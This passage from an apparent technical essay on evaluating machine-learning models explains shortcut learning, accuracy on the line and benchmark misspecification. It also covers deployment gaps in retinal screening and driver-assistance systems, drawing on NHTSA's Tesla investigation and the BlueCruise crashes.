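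Rotating the test sessions requires extra training and has other drawbacks. In every round, developers have to choose the settings again without using that round's test sessions, or the scores will be too high. The models from different rounds share most of their training data, so their scores aren't independent, and a standard error that treats them as independent is only approximate. The average score describes the method of building a model, not the particular model a company will ship, which it will normally train on all the sessions.

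Rotation also means that after a few months of development, the team has seen every session's score many times and has adapted its choices to them. With several dozen sessions, a sensible compromise is to rotate among most of them during development and keep the most recent ones for a single final test. With only four or five sites, a separate final set would be too small to show much, so the team is better off rotating over all of them, publishing each site's score, and collecting images at a new site before relying on the model there.

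## Shortcuts that survive in held-out sessions

Adding held-out sessions makes a score more precise, but it can't expose a misleading cue that works equally well in all of them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the model can do well from the ground alone.

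Suppose the ground matches the animal in 90% of the training photographs, so a model that goes only by the ground gets 90% of them right. If the ground also matches the animal in 90% of the photographs from held-out sessions, with new places, dates and cameras, the model scores 90% again and the gap between the two scores is zero. In a region where farmers keep many cows in sandy yards, so that the ground matches only half the time, the model scores 50%, no better than guessing.

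A session-disjoint split exposes reliance on cues that identify a session, such as one afternoon's light, because those cues no longer help predict the label in a new session. But as long as people photograph cows in pastures, the ground under a cow still helps a model recognize it in held-out sessions, so the split doesn't expose that shortcut.

Even holding out whole hospitals may not reveal a shortcut. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, describes a 2019 study of a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. Other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with tubes, so the model could probably use the same cue to score well there. The patients who most need the model have not been diagnosed yet, so they have no tube.

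### Accuracy on the line

For years, benchmark results made such shortcuts seem to do little harm. When researchers train many models on the same data, the models' OOD scores often rise roughly linearly with their ID scores, a pattern called accuracy on the line.

Taori and colleagues reported in 2020 that image classifiers with higher accuracy on the original test data also tend to have higher accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same relation on variants of two standard photo collections, on satellite images and on the iWildCam camera traps. It held across network types, training settings, training set sizes and training times, but was weaker for the Camelyon17 tissue patches and some artificially corrupted photographs.

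Formally, a set of models is on the line if there are a number $a$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ such that, for every model $f$,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)-a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. Models with higher ID scores have higher OOD scores if $a$ is positive and lower OOD scores if $a$ is negative. Researchers usually report the correlation between the transformed scores.

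The line is compatible with a large drop in performance, since every model could lose 20 points in new places and still keep its rank. But it seems to rule out features that raise the ID score and lower the OOD score, because models that rely on them would fall in rank. Many researchers therefore took the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare.

The cows and camels show why this inference is weak. Suppose a model that goes by the animal's shape gets 80% right everywhere, and other models go by the ground for some share of their images:

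| Share of images decided by the ground | Accuracy where the ground matches in 90% (training and held-out sessions) | Accuracy where it matches in 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 85% | 65% |
| All | 90% | 50% |

In the held-out sessions, these models lie exactly on a rising line. The models that rely most on the ground are at the top, but they do worst where the ground stops matching.

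### What a split needs in order to penalise a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, treat the line as a symptom of badly chosen test data. Their argument has four premises:

1. A benchmark tests robustness to shortcuts only if models that use a shortcut do worse on its OOD data than models that ignore it.
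2. That happens only if the correlation behind the shortcut changes enough between training and test, and in the right direction.
3. When it does change enough, accuracy on the line disappears.
4. Most of the popular benchmarks show accuracy on the line.

Most of these benchmarks therefore lack the kind of shift that would lower the score of a model relying on a shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such benchmarks misspecified.

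They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the second premise. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 precursor, states one such condition in words. The correlation between the non-causal features and the label must reverse out of distribution, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

The cow example shows what "sufficiently" means. Let $q$ be the share of test images in which the ground matches the animal, and $w$ the share of images for which a model goes by the ground. Its accuracy is

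$$0.8\,(1-w)+q\,w \;=\; 0.8+w\,(q-0.8).$$

A model can get 80% accuracy from the animal's shape, so relying on the ground instead lowers its score only if $q$, the fraction of new-session images in which the ground matches the animal, is below 0.8. If the match falls from 0.90 to $q = 0.83$ in new sessions, the shift is real, and every model that uses the ground loses some accuracy. But a model that relies entirely on the ground still scores 83%, compared with 80% for a model that uses only shape.

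Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, ran a small experiment of this kind with artificial numbers. They generated an outcome $y$ from a causal feature $x$ and several non-causal features $\mathbf{r}$:

$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}.$$

In the training data, $s$ was 1. One model used only the causal feature $x$, and another used all the features. The model with all the features predicted better when $s$ was also 1 in the test data, but the model with only $x$ predicted better when $s$ was −1, which reversed the correlation.

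If $\mathbf{r}$ is unrelated to $x$ and there is plenty of training data, then between these extremes the model with all the features is wrong by $(1-s)\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ plus noise, and the causal model is wrong by $s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$ plus noise. The first error is smaller whenever $s$ is above one half, so using the non-causal features increases test error only if they lose more than half their effect.

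The third premise holds in only one direction. A benchmark that shows the line probably doesn't penalise shortcuts, but a benchmark without the line may just be noisy. Camelyon17 is probably an example, because results at its test hospital vary widely between identical training runs, which would blur any line.

### Which benchmarks pass

For the fourth premise, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most of the leading ones still display accuracy on the line. The satellite images in WILDS, which Koh and colleagues split by year, are an example of how a careful split can miss shortcuts. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces its own benchmark, points out that the later images do not reverse the correlations in the training data, such as the different mix of labels in African and other regions. Miller and colleagues also found accuracy on the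 line in these images, among other datasets.

The condition is easiest to meet with artificial data. ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour predicts the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a version with three domains, labelled +90%, +80% and −90%, in which the relation between colour and label is reversed in the third. Standard methods had high accuracy in the first two domains and did poorly in the third.

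The same experiments suggest what training data would help. Adding another domain in which colour had the usual meaning (+70%) left a wide gap between the worst domain and the typical one. Adding a domain with the reversed meaning (−80%) made the gap much smaller. One group of sessions that contradicts a shortcut can therefore help much more than additional sessions that share it.

Methods also differ more when the test penalises shortcuts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on the seven DomainBed datasets and found that carefully tuned standard training matched the best of the others. On the *Spawrious* benchmark, which deliberately includes misleading correlations, standard training ranked last, an average of 7.3 points behind the best method. Similar scores on DomainBed are therefore not evidence that methods resist shortcuts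 equally well.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes tests on medical images in which the researchers added an extreme artificial correlation to the data and flipped it in the test environment. Standard training did worse than chance there. Specialised methods did better, but still far worse than standard training on data without the added correlation.

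Those tests also show a weakness in the comparisons from the section on measuring the drop. A reference model that had learned the test environment's version of the correlation scored exceptionally well, but would have failed anywhere else. So if developers train a second model on images from the test sessions to estimate how much a shift lowers performance, part of that model's advantage may come from those sessions' shortcuts.

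Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise researchers who study robustness to shortcuts to prefer benchmarks where models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are not strongly positively correlated. They also advise against averaging results over datasets, because this hides the few where shortcuts reduce accuracy, and against using an evaluation that differs from the intended use to choose models. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can break a correlation that normally holds.

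The word "misspecified" is fair to a benchmark meant to test for shortcuts, but less fair to WILDS, which Koh and colleagues built to represent shifts that occur in real use, whatever their cause. *OoD Bench* (2022) describes the difference in more neutral terms. Under diversity shift, the test data have features that the training data lack, such as a new scanner's colours. Under correlation shift, the same features appear in both sets, but their relation to the label has changed. Holding out sessions reliably produces diversity shift but produces correlation shift only by chance.

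### Searching for the images on which better models do worse

A benchmark can show the line as a whole and still contain images on which a shortcut does harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such images with a method called OODSelect. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training domains, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out images from those domains.
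2. Record which OOD images each model gets right.
3. Choose a number of images, $S$, and search for the $S$ OOD images on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with the ID accuracy across models.

There are too many possible subsets to check one by one, so the researchers give each image a weight between 0 and 1, add a penalty that keeps the total weight close to $S$, and adjust the weights by gradient descent.

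They repeated the search for many values of $S$ and looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, a pattern they call accuracy on the inverse line. The table shows these subsets with their reported correlations. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't distort it.

| OOD data | Images | Correlation, all images | Largest inverse subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
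| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (text) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue patches, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Object photos (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue patches, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
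| Camera traps | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

In the chest X-ray task, models had to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. They were trained on four public collections and tested on a fifth, so the split is site-disjoint. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the full test set but worse on a subset containing three quarters of its images.

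Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers do not drive their results, which is true for the X-rays and the camera traps. At hospital 5 and on the sketches, however, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so a minority of models probably produce the negative figure.

The camera-trap images come from the collection that Beery and colleagues published, with three cameras used for training and a fourth for testing. In the published examples, images outside the subset resemble the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. Images inside it show bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared at night. Plausibly, the models with the highest ID accuracy gained some of it from features of well-lit daytime images.

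The researchers also used AI models to describe the subsets in words. The descriptions for the camera traps mentioned frost, motion blur, extreme weather and glare, but the researchers found the method unreliable. They had better evidence for the X-rays, which come with patient records. The share of X-rays without findings was nearly the same in the subset as in the full set (39% and 38%), but a category of pleural conditions was more common in the subset (68% compared with 61%). The subset also differed in the patients' sex and race and in how often the X-rays showed support devices such as tubes.

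**Separating shortcuts from difficulty.** The researchers compared their subsets with two other kinds of subset of the same size. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, while subsets of the images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero. The researchers conclude that OODSelect doesn't simply collect difficult or mislabelled images.

The X-ray results are convincing evidence that OODSelect does more than pick hard images. The correlation was −0.40 among the 5,000 X-rays that models most often got wrong, against −0.98 among the 5,000 that OODSelect chose. Other comparisons are less clear. Many of the smallest "hard" subsets have a correlation of exactly 0.00, as expected if every model fails on every image, because the scores then don't vary. For VLCS at 800 images, the correlation is −0.23 for the hard images and −0.33 for the selected ones, a difference well within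 the margin of error. At hospital 5, the 500 hardest images had a clearly negative rank correlation (−0.63), while the 500 selected ones had a positive one (0.33).

The researchers also tried selecting the test images whose CLIP embeddings were least similar to those of the training images. Across datasets, this often gave positive correlations, and never the weak and negative ones that they found with OODSelect. A developer who looks for shortcut failures by inspecting the most unusual images is therefore likely to miss them.

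### What the search does and doesn't prove

The existence of a large subset on which the ranking reverses proves very little. Suppose model A gets 80% of the test images right and model B gets 70% right, with independent errors. Then only A is right on 24% of the images, and only B is right on 14%. If we delete slightly more than 10% of the test images, choosing only ones that A gets right and B gets wrong, B leads on the rest, which is almost 90% of the test set.

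Accidental differences of this kind mostly cancel across thousands of models, unless the search fits them too closely. To guard against that, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched with 60% of the models, used 20% to choose the best version of the subset, and calculated the published correlations on the remaining 20%. For the X-rays, they also searched with some families of network and tested on others. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear, so different kinds of network seem to make some of the same mistakes.

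But both groups of models were tested on the same images, so the study shows that new models fail on these particular X-rays but does not show that they would fail on similar X-rays from next year. To establish that, researchers would have to describe a subset with a rule, such as "infrared images with a partly hidden animal", and apply the rule to images not used in the search. A developer with enough held-out sessions could search for a rule in half of them and test it on the other half.

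The search also requires many models. The researchers estimate that a stable correlation takes about 610 models for the tissue patches and 1,010 for VLCS, so few teams could repeat the search on their own data. The researchers have published their subsets for the public benchmarks.

The subsets may also be uninformative about large pretrained models. When the researchers tested vision-language models without any training on these tasks, accuracy on the selected images rose with ID accuracy in every dataset, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They do not take this as a sign of robustness, since the models may have seen both sets of images in pretraining, or neither. The result is consistent with the idea that the subsets capture shortcuts specific to one training set, which a model not trained on that set would not be expected to share.

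In one version of their abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of mixing different kinds of images. In the conference proceedings, they write only that it "can be". The weaker claim better fits the uneven results across the seven datasets.

### Whether the average is enough

Other researchers hold that a correlation isn't spurious if it survives in the full OOD data. If next year's photographs come from similar places, the model that relies on the ground will again get 90% right and the model that relies on the animal 80%. A developer who needs the highest average accuracy and has good reason to expect similar places should choose the model that relies on the ground. OODSelect does not contradict this, because models that do better in-distribution still do better on the full test set.

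Reversals may also be rare. Machlanski and colleagues argue that a non-causal feature can be stable across all the places where people will use a model, in which case discarding it wastes information. Their example is predicting an illness from its symptoms. They re-examined a 2024 study by Nastl and Hardt, which used tabular data such as income and voting records and found that models given only the supposed causes predicted worse in new places than models given all the features. Many of the non-causal features had hardly shifted between places, while several supposed causes had shifted a great deal.

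Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that an average is a narrow way to judge harm. If a bias exists throughout society, such as the association of certain jobs with men, data collected anywhere will contain it. A model that relies on the bias will do well on average in every test while failing the people who don't fit the association.

The model that relies on the ground gets every cow on sand wrong, so its 10% of errors are not spread evenly over the photographs. Similarly, the correlation between chest tubes and collapsed lungs can do harm without reversing at another hospital, because it already fails for untreated patients at every hospital. How often correlations reverse between sites therefore matters less than whether the exceptions within each site are the most important cases.

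### Equal scores, different features

Models with the same score can rely on different features. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They found that such models can behave very differently in deployment, in fields including computer vision and medical imaging.

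Suppose one network identifies the animal by its shape and is right in 90% of photographs, whatever the ground. Another identifies it by the ground, which matches the animal in 90% of photographs in both the training and held-out sessions. Both networks score 90%, however many such sessions are held out, so the developers have no reason to prefer either, and chance in the training run may decide which one they get. Where the match falls to 50%, the network that uses shape still scores 90%, but the one that uses the ground scores 50%.

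Session-disjoint tests reduce this problem by separating models that rely on session cues from models that don't, but they can't separate two models whose features are equally useful in every session the developers collected.

The developers could still tell these two models apart without collecting new data if someone recorded the type of ground in each test photograph. Of 1,000 held-out photographs, about 100 show an animal on the "wrong" ground. The model that relies on the ground gets all 100 wrong, and the other gets about 90 right. For collapsed lungs, the developers could measure the detection rate separately for patients without a tube. This works only for cues that somebody has thought of, and only if the test set contains exceptions. If every held-out X-ray of a collapsed lung shows a tube, the developers need X-rays taken before treatment.

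## Deployment failures that held-out sessions do not reveal

A split only rearranges images that developers have already collected, so it can't supply missing ones, such as X-rays of untreated patients. To get from "the model passes on unseen sessions" to "the model is safe to deploy", developers need four further premises:

1. The recorded sessions resemble the ones in which people will use the model.
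2. They include the conditions in which a mistake is dangerous.
3. The score weighs errors by the harm they do.
4. The model, the equipment and the people who use it stay as they were during the test.

A session-disjoint split supports none of these by itself. Each can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence.

### Photographs that the test left out

Diabetes can damage the retina and lead to blindness if doctors find the damage too late. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only some 200 retinal specialists, so a model that reads photographs of the retina could be especially useful there. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such a model with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the country's own screening programme, a closer match to the intended setting than most developers achieve.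 But all the photographs were gradable, so the comparison could not show what happens when a clinic produces one that is too poor to grade.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a system of this kind. They found that local circumstances affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience. The system rejected poor-quality images, so some patients left without a result.

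Rejecting a bad photograph is more sensible than guessing, but the effect on patients depends on what the clinic does next. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have the disease. If the system rejects the photographs of a fifth of both the sick and the healthy patients and finds 95% of the disease in the rest, it detects 76 cases, misses 4, and leaves 20 ungraded.

| How the clinic or the test treats rejected patients | Sick patients found |
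| --- | --- |
| The test leaves them out | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| The clinic does nothing more | 76 of 100 |
| The clinic refers them all, and half of them go | 86 of 100 |
| The clinic refers them all, and all of them go | 96 of 100 |

The last row looks best, but it also means sending 180 healthy people to a specialist. A test on gradable photographs gives 95% in all of these cases.

Developers can look for this problem before deployment. For example, an agronomist who deletes blurred photographs before labeling the rest has made the same selection, including in her held-out sessions. If she records how many photographs she took in each session, how many she discarded and why, she can at least report what share of her photographs the score covers.

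The more direct remedy is a silent trial. The developers install the system where people will use it and let it process every image. Staff work as usual without seeing its output, so its errors don't harm patients. Specialists grade the same images independently. The developers then calculate the share of rejected images and the model's errors at each clinic, counting rejected patients in the total.

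A silent trial still can't show what people do with the output. This mattered in the Thai clinics, where many of the problems lay in the nurses' work and the patients' experience. Beede and colleagues also found that nurses differed in their ability to assess retinal photographs, so a model's effect probably differs between nurses. Measuring that effect takes a second trial, in which staff use the output and someone checks it.

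*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a trial of this second kind. Between December 2018 and March 2020, researchers screened 7,940 patients in Thailand for inclusion and analysed 7,651. The system gave a reading and a referral recommendation on the spot, and regional retina specialists read every image again as a safety check. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%.

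The trial gives much stronger evidence for deployment in Thailand than any split of old photographs could. However, it doesn't show how many patients were referred only because of an ungradable image. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but that total also includes referrals for eye disease and low visual acuity.

The clinic is also the independent unit in such a trial. If eleven clinics had no serious failures, the zero-failure bound would still allow for serious failures at up to 24% of similar clinics.

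### Conditions that a sample of sessions misses

A test set will usually lack a rare condition even if its sessions are drawn at random from real use. If a condition occurs in a share $r$ of sessions, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen sessions all lack it is $(1-r)^n$. For example, if dense fog occurs in 1 session out of 200, the chance that a test set of 20 sessions contains no dense fog is $0.995^{20}\approx 0.905$.

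| Test sessions | No session has it, if it occurs in 1 of 50 | No session has it, if it occurs in 1 of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% |
| 200 | 2% | 37% |
| 600 | under 0.01% | 5% |

A company whose cars make 2,000 trips a day will encounter fog about ten times daily, so it can collect more failures in its first week of deployment than its test could have found in years.

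Including fog in the test set in its natural proportion would hardly help reveal the failure. If fog makes up 0.5% of the data, and the model gets 90% right in ordinary sessions and 20% in fog, its true average is 89.65%. That loss of 0.35 points is far smaller than the margin of error of a test with a few dozen sessions.

#### The investigation of Tesla's driving system

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has been investigating failures of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in poor visibility since October 2024. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to phase out radar, it added a degradation detection system, which is software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

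NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closes the preliminary stage of the agency's investigation into Tesla's FSD. The agency started with four crash reports and had identified nine crashes, one fatal, by the end of that stage. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

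Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

The public record does not include Tesla's test data, so it does not show whether Tesla tested in fog, glare and dust. NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026 describes such conditions as relatively common, so rarity alone is a weak explanation. Combinations of conditions may still be rare. For example, if glare occurs on 1 trip in 20 and a stopped vehicle blocks the lane on 1 in 50, and the two are independent, both occur on 1 trip in 1,000. A test set can then include many trips with glare and many with stopped vehicles, but none with both.

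In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for data that would settle the matter. For two versions of the detection software, it requested the size of the training, validation and test sets, and the number of items in each set that show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also requested counts of correct and incorrect detections, and ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that makes the software react. Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026.

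The investigation is now an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall, and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs to October 2026 and lists no recall resulting from it. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* on new federal filings about crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, was reportedly switched on. The filings don't establish that either system caused the crashes, and redactions limit what the public can learn from them.

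#### Staged scenarios

Instead of waiting for fog, developers can produce it or seek it out. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of future sessions with condition $c$, and $f_c$ the share of those sessions in which the model fails. The overall failure rate is

$$F=\sum_c \pi_c f_c .$$

A random test estimates the overall failure rate $F$ directly but wastes nearly all its sessions on easy conditions. A staged test estimates the failure rate $f_c$ for one condition $c$ at a time, and the developers get the frequency $\pi_c$ of each condition from weather records or the logs of cars already on the road.

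Suppose the model passes 59 independent sessions in fog. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in fog is then 5%. Since fog occurs in 0.5% of sessions, failures in fog affect at most 0.025% of all sessions, at the same confidence. Showing this with randomly sampled sessions would take about 12,000 sessions without a failure.

The saving depends on several assumptions. If the cars are sold in a coastal town where fog occurs in 1 session out of 50, the limit on failures is four times as high. Artificial fog on a test track may scatter light differently from real fog. And 59 runs on one track on one afternoon are much closer to a single session than to 59, because they share many conditions, as images from the same session do. The developers therefore have to vary the place, the time of day, the vehicle ahead and the fog density.

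Developers also need a list of conditions to stage. The natural source is the conditions in which they tell customers that the system works. They can count the test sessions that contain each condition, and if there are none, they can either stage the condition or remove it from the list. This is harder when the claims are broad. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain several statements, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk, its chief executive, that it "can operate in all conditions".

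Removing a condition from the permitted list means the model must also recognise when it has left the permitted conditions. A per-image score is a poor test of this because it ignores timing. At 65 miles an hour a car covers 29 metres each second, so a detector that recognises glare one second before impact classifies the image correctly but too late to help the driver. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla for the intervals between the obscurity coming into view, the software recognising it, and the alert. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise.

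### Errors that do different amounts of harm

An average treats each error as equally bad, or weighs it by something unrelated to harm, such as how common its class is. Suppose a street test set contains 9,800 vehicles and 200 pedestrians, and two detectors get these results:

| | Vehicles found | Pedestrians found | All objects found | Pedestrians missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | 97% | 60% | 96.3% | 80 |
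| Detector B | 95% | 90% | 94.9% | 20 |

Detector A has the better average score but misses four times as many people as detector B. Macro-F1, which averages over classes, would rank B higher here, but it would still not show a difference within a class, such as between pedestrians at night and pedestrians during the day.

In tumour detection, measuring accuracy by patch can hide missed patients. Suppose two patients have cancer in a lymph node. One slide has 2,000 small patches with tumour, and the other, from a patient whose cancer has only begun to spread, has five. A model that finds 98% of the tumour patches on the first slide and none on the second finds 97.8% of all tumour patches but misses one of the two patients.

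The harm of an error also determines where to set the threshold for acting. If failing to brake does harm $H$ and braking needlessly does harm $B$, and the detector gives a probability $p$ that there is a real obstacle, braking is the better choice when

$$p>\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If a missed obstacle is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above about 0.1%. In practice, such a car would brake repeatedly for bridges and signs, and drivers would switch the system off or learn to ignore it. The harm of one needless stop doesn't include the harm that results when drivers do this.

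Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that its cruise control stops responding to stationary objects at speeds above 62 miles an hour, to avoid sudden braking for bridges and roadside signs. Above that speed, the car depends on other systems, such as automatic emergency braking. Average accuracy would favour this design, because if a car passes 9,990 harmless stationary objects for every 10 stopped vehicles, ignoring all of them is right 99.9% of the time.

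In 2024, two Ford cars with BlueCruise switched on struck stopped vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that neither the drivers nor the system braked or tried to steer around the vehicles. She also reports Ford's reply that investigators found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. A system can fail this way without a defect if its design accepts this kind of error.

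Regulators have treated false braking and missed detections very differently. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that on 2 July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into needless braking, citing the low hazard demonstrated. On the same day, NHTSA sent Tesla questions about poor visibility, including whether each update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in such conditions also changed the rate of missed detections. Comparing a single accuracy figure before and after an update could not answer that, because fewer false alarms can offset more misses.

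The remedy is to set limits on each dangerous kind of error, by class and condition, before testing. A developer might require that the model miss at most 5% of pedestrians at night. Showing this with 95% confidence requires the model to find all of 59 independent pedestrians, all but one of 93, or all but two of 124. Pedestrians filmed on the same street on the same evening don't count as independent.

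Testing such limits takes a lot of data. Five classes of object in six conditions make 30 combinations, which require 1,770 encounters at 59 each. Good models also often fail the smallest test. A model with a true miss rate of 1% for pedestrians would miss at least one of the 59 in 45% of tests, and it would almost certainly fail at least one of 30 such tests. Developers therefore have to use larger samples that allow a few misses, and set strict limits only for combinations where a miss can kill somebody.

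### Changes after the test

A test score applies to only one version of a model. Within about three years, Tesla removed a sensor, added the detection software and then updated it, and a score for one of these configurations is weak evidence of how the next will perform. In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. That would not change any image test score, but it could well affect how quickly drivers react, and NHTSA has asked which studies supported the change.

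#### New equipment and new objects

A paired test is the quickest way to measure the effect of an equipment change. If a pathology laboratory buys a new slide scanner, it can scan the same 200 glass slides on both machines. If the model is right only on the old scanner's image for 14 slides and only on the new scanner's image for 4, its accuracy has dropped by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.1. Using 200 different slides for each scanner would raise the standard error to roughly 3.3, and a drop of the same size could easily be due to chance.

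Gradual change has no clear starting date, and a good result one year does not guarantee a good result the next. The cattle model of Shagor and colleagues still recognised coat colour well in 2025 but did much worse in 2026. New kinds of object are an even harder problem. A classifier has no label for a species or type of vehicle that first appears after training, so it normally assigns one it already has. Even a model built to flag unfamiliar animals, such as the camera-trap model in Mozambique, misses some of them.

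#### People who adapt to the system

Drivers and doctors change their behaviour once a system usually works. For a car whose driver is supposed to catch its mistakes, the chance of a crash at a stopped vehicle is roughly

$$P(\text{system misses it})\times P(\text{driver misses it}\mid\text{system misses it}).$$

Suppose a driver-assistance system misses 1 in 100 stopped vehicles and an attentive driver misses 1 in 100 of those, causing one crash per 10,000 encounters. An update reduces the system's misses to 1 in 500, but the driver now trusts it, often looks at a phone, and misses 1 in 10 of the vehicles the system misses. The crash rate doubles to one per 5,000 encounters even though the model's score on recorded images has improved greatly, because that score doesn't include the driver's misses.

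Accident reports provide some of the evidence that the second factor changes. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the two BlueCruise crashes. It attributes the Philadelphia crash to a driver who was impaired by alcohol and distracted, probably by a phone, through overreliance on the system and misuse of it. The driver in San Antonio was probably looking at a navigation screen. In both cars, the driver-monitoring camera failed to detect glances away from the road.

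Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, said that drivers with such systems switched on are much more likely than others to look at phones or the car's screens (Associated Press, *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety*, 2026).

Two crashes with distracted drivers can't show how often this happens, and people also drive drunk or distracted without any assistance. Ford's early research is more informative because it tested ordinary users. In a trial of a competitor's hands-free system, Jacobs reports, four out of five participants missed important warnings as it switched off, and a quarter believed it could keep steering without lane markings. Ford redesigned its displays before the launch. The company says it has found no sign of confusion among customers since then, and that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention,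 according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*.

That last claim depends on whether its condition holds. Ford also cites more than half a billion miles driven with the system, and it has reported three fatal crashes in which its driving technology was suspected to be engaged. That is about one per 170 million miles, but with only three events the 95% interval runs from one per 57 million to one per 800 million. The rate would also need to be compared with that of unassisted driving on the same highways, which are safer than ordinary roads.

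Developers can have recruited users drive for weeks with an instructor who can intervene, and measure how the users' attention and reaction times change between the first day and the last. The users should resemble customers. NHTSA asks Tesla how it recruited the participants in any such studies the company submits.

#### Monitoring and retesting

Some failures will get past all these tests, so developers need to find them early in use. The simplest method is to draw a random sample of the model's outputs every month and have experts label them. Suppose a model was right 90% of the time in testing, and the team investigates whenever 84 or fewer of 100 sampled images are right:

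| True accuracy now | Chance that the month's sample triggers an investigation |
| --- | --- |
| 90% (no change) | 4% |
| 85% | 43% |
| 80% | 87% |

The team will investigate a false alarm about once every two years. It will usually notice a ten-point drop within a month and a five-point drop within two or three months. These figures assume that the 100 images come from different sessions.

Finding rare misses takes a much larger sample. If the model overlooks a tumour in 1 of every 1,000 images that it calls healthy, experts have to review about 3,000 of those images for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing only the images it flags would never reveal these misses. In the Thai trial, specialists reread every image, which solves the problem, but the programme couldn't do this permanently with one retinal specialist for more than 20,000 patients.

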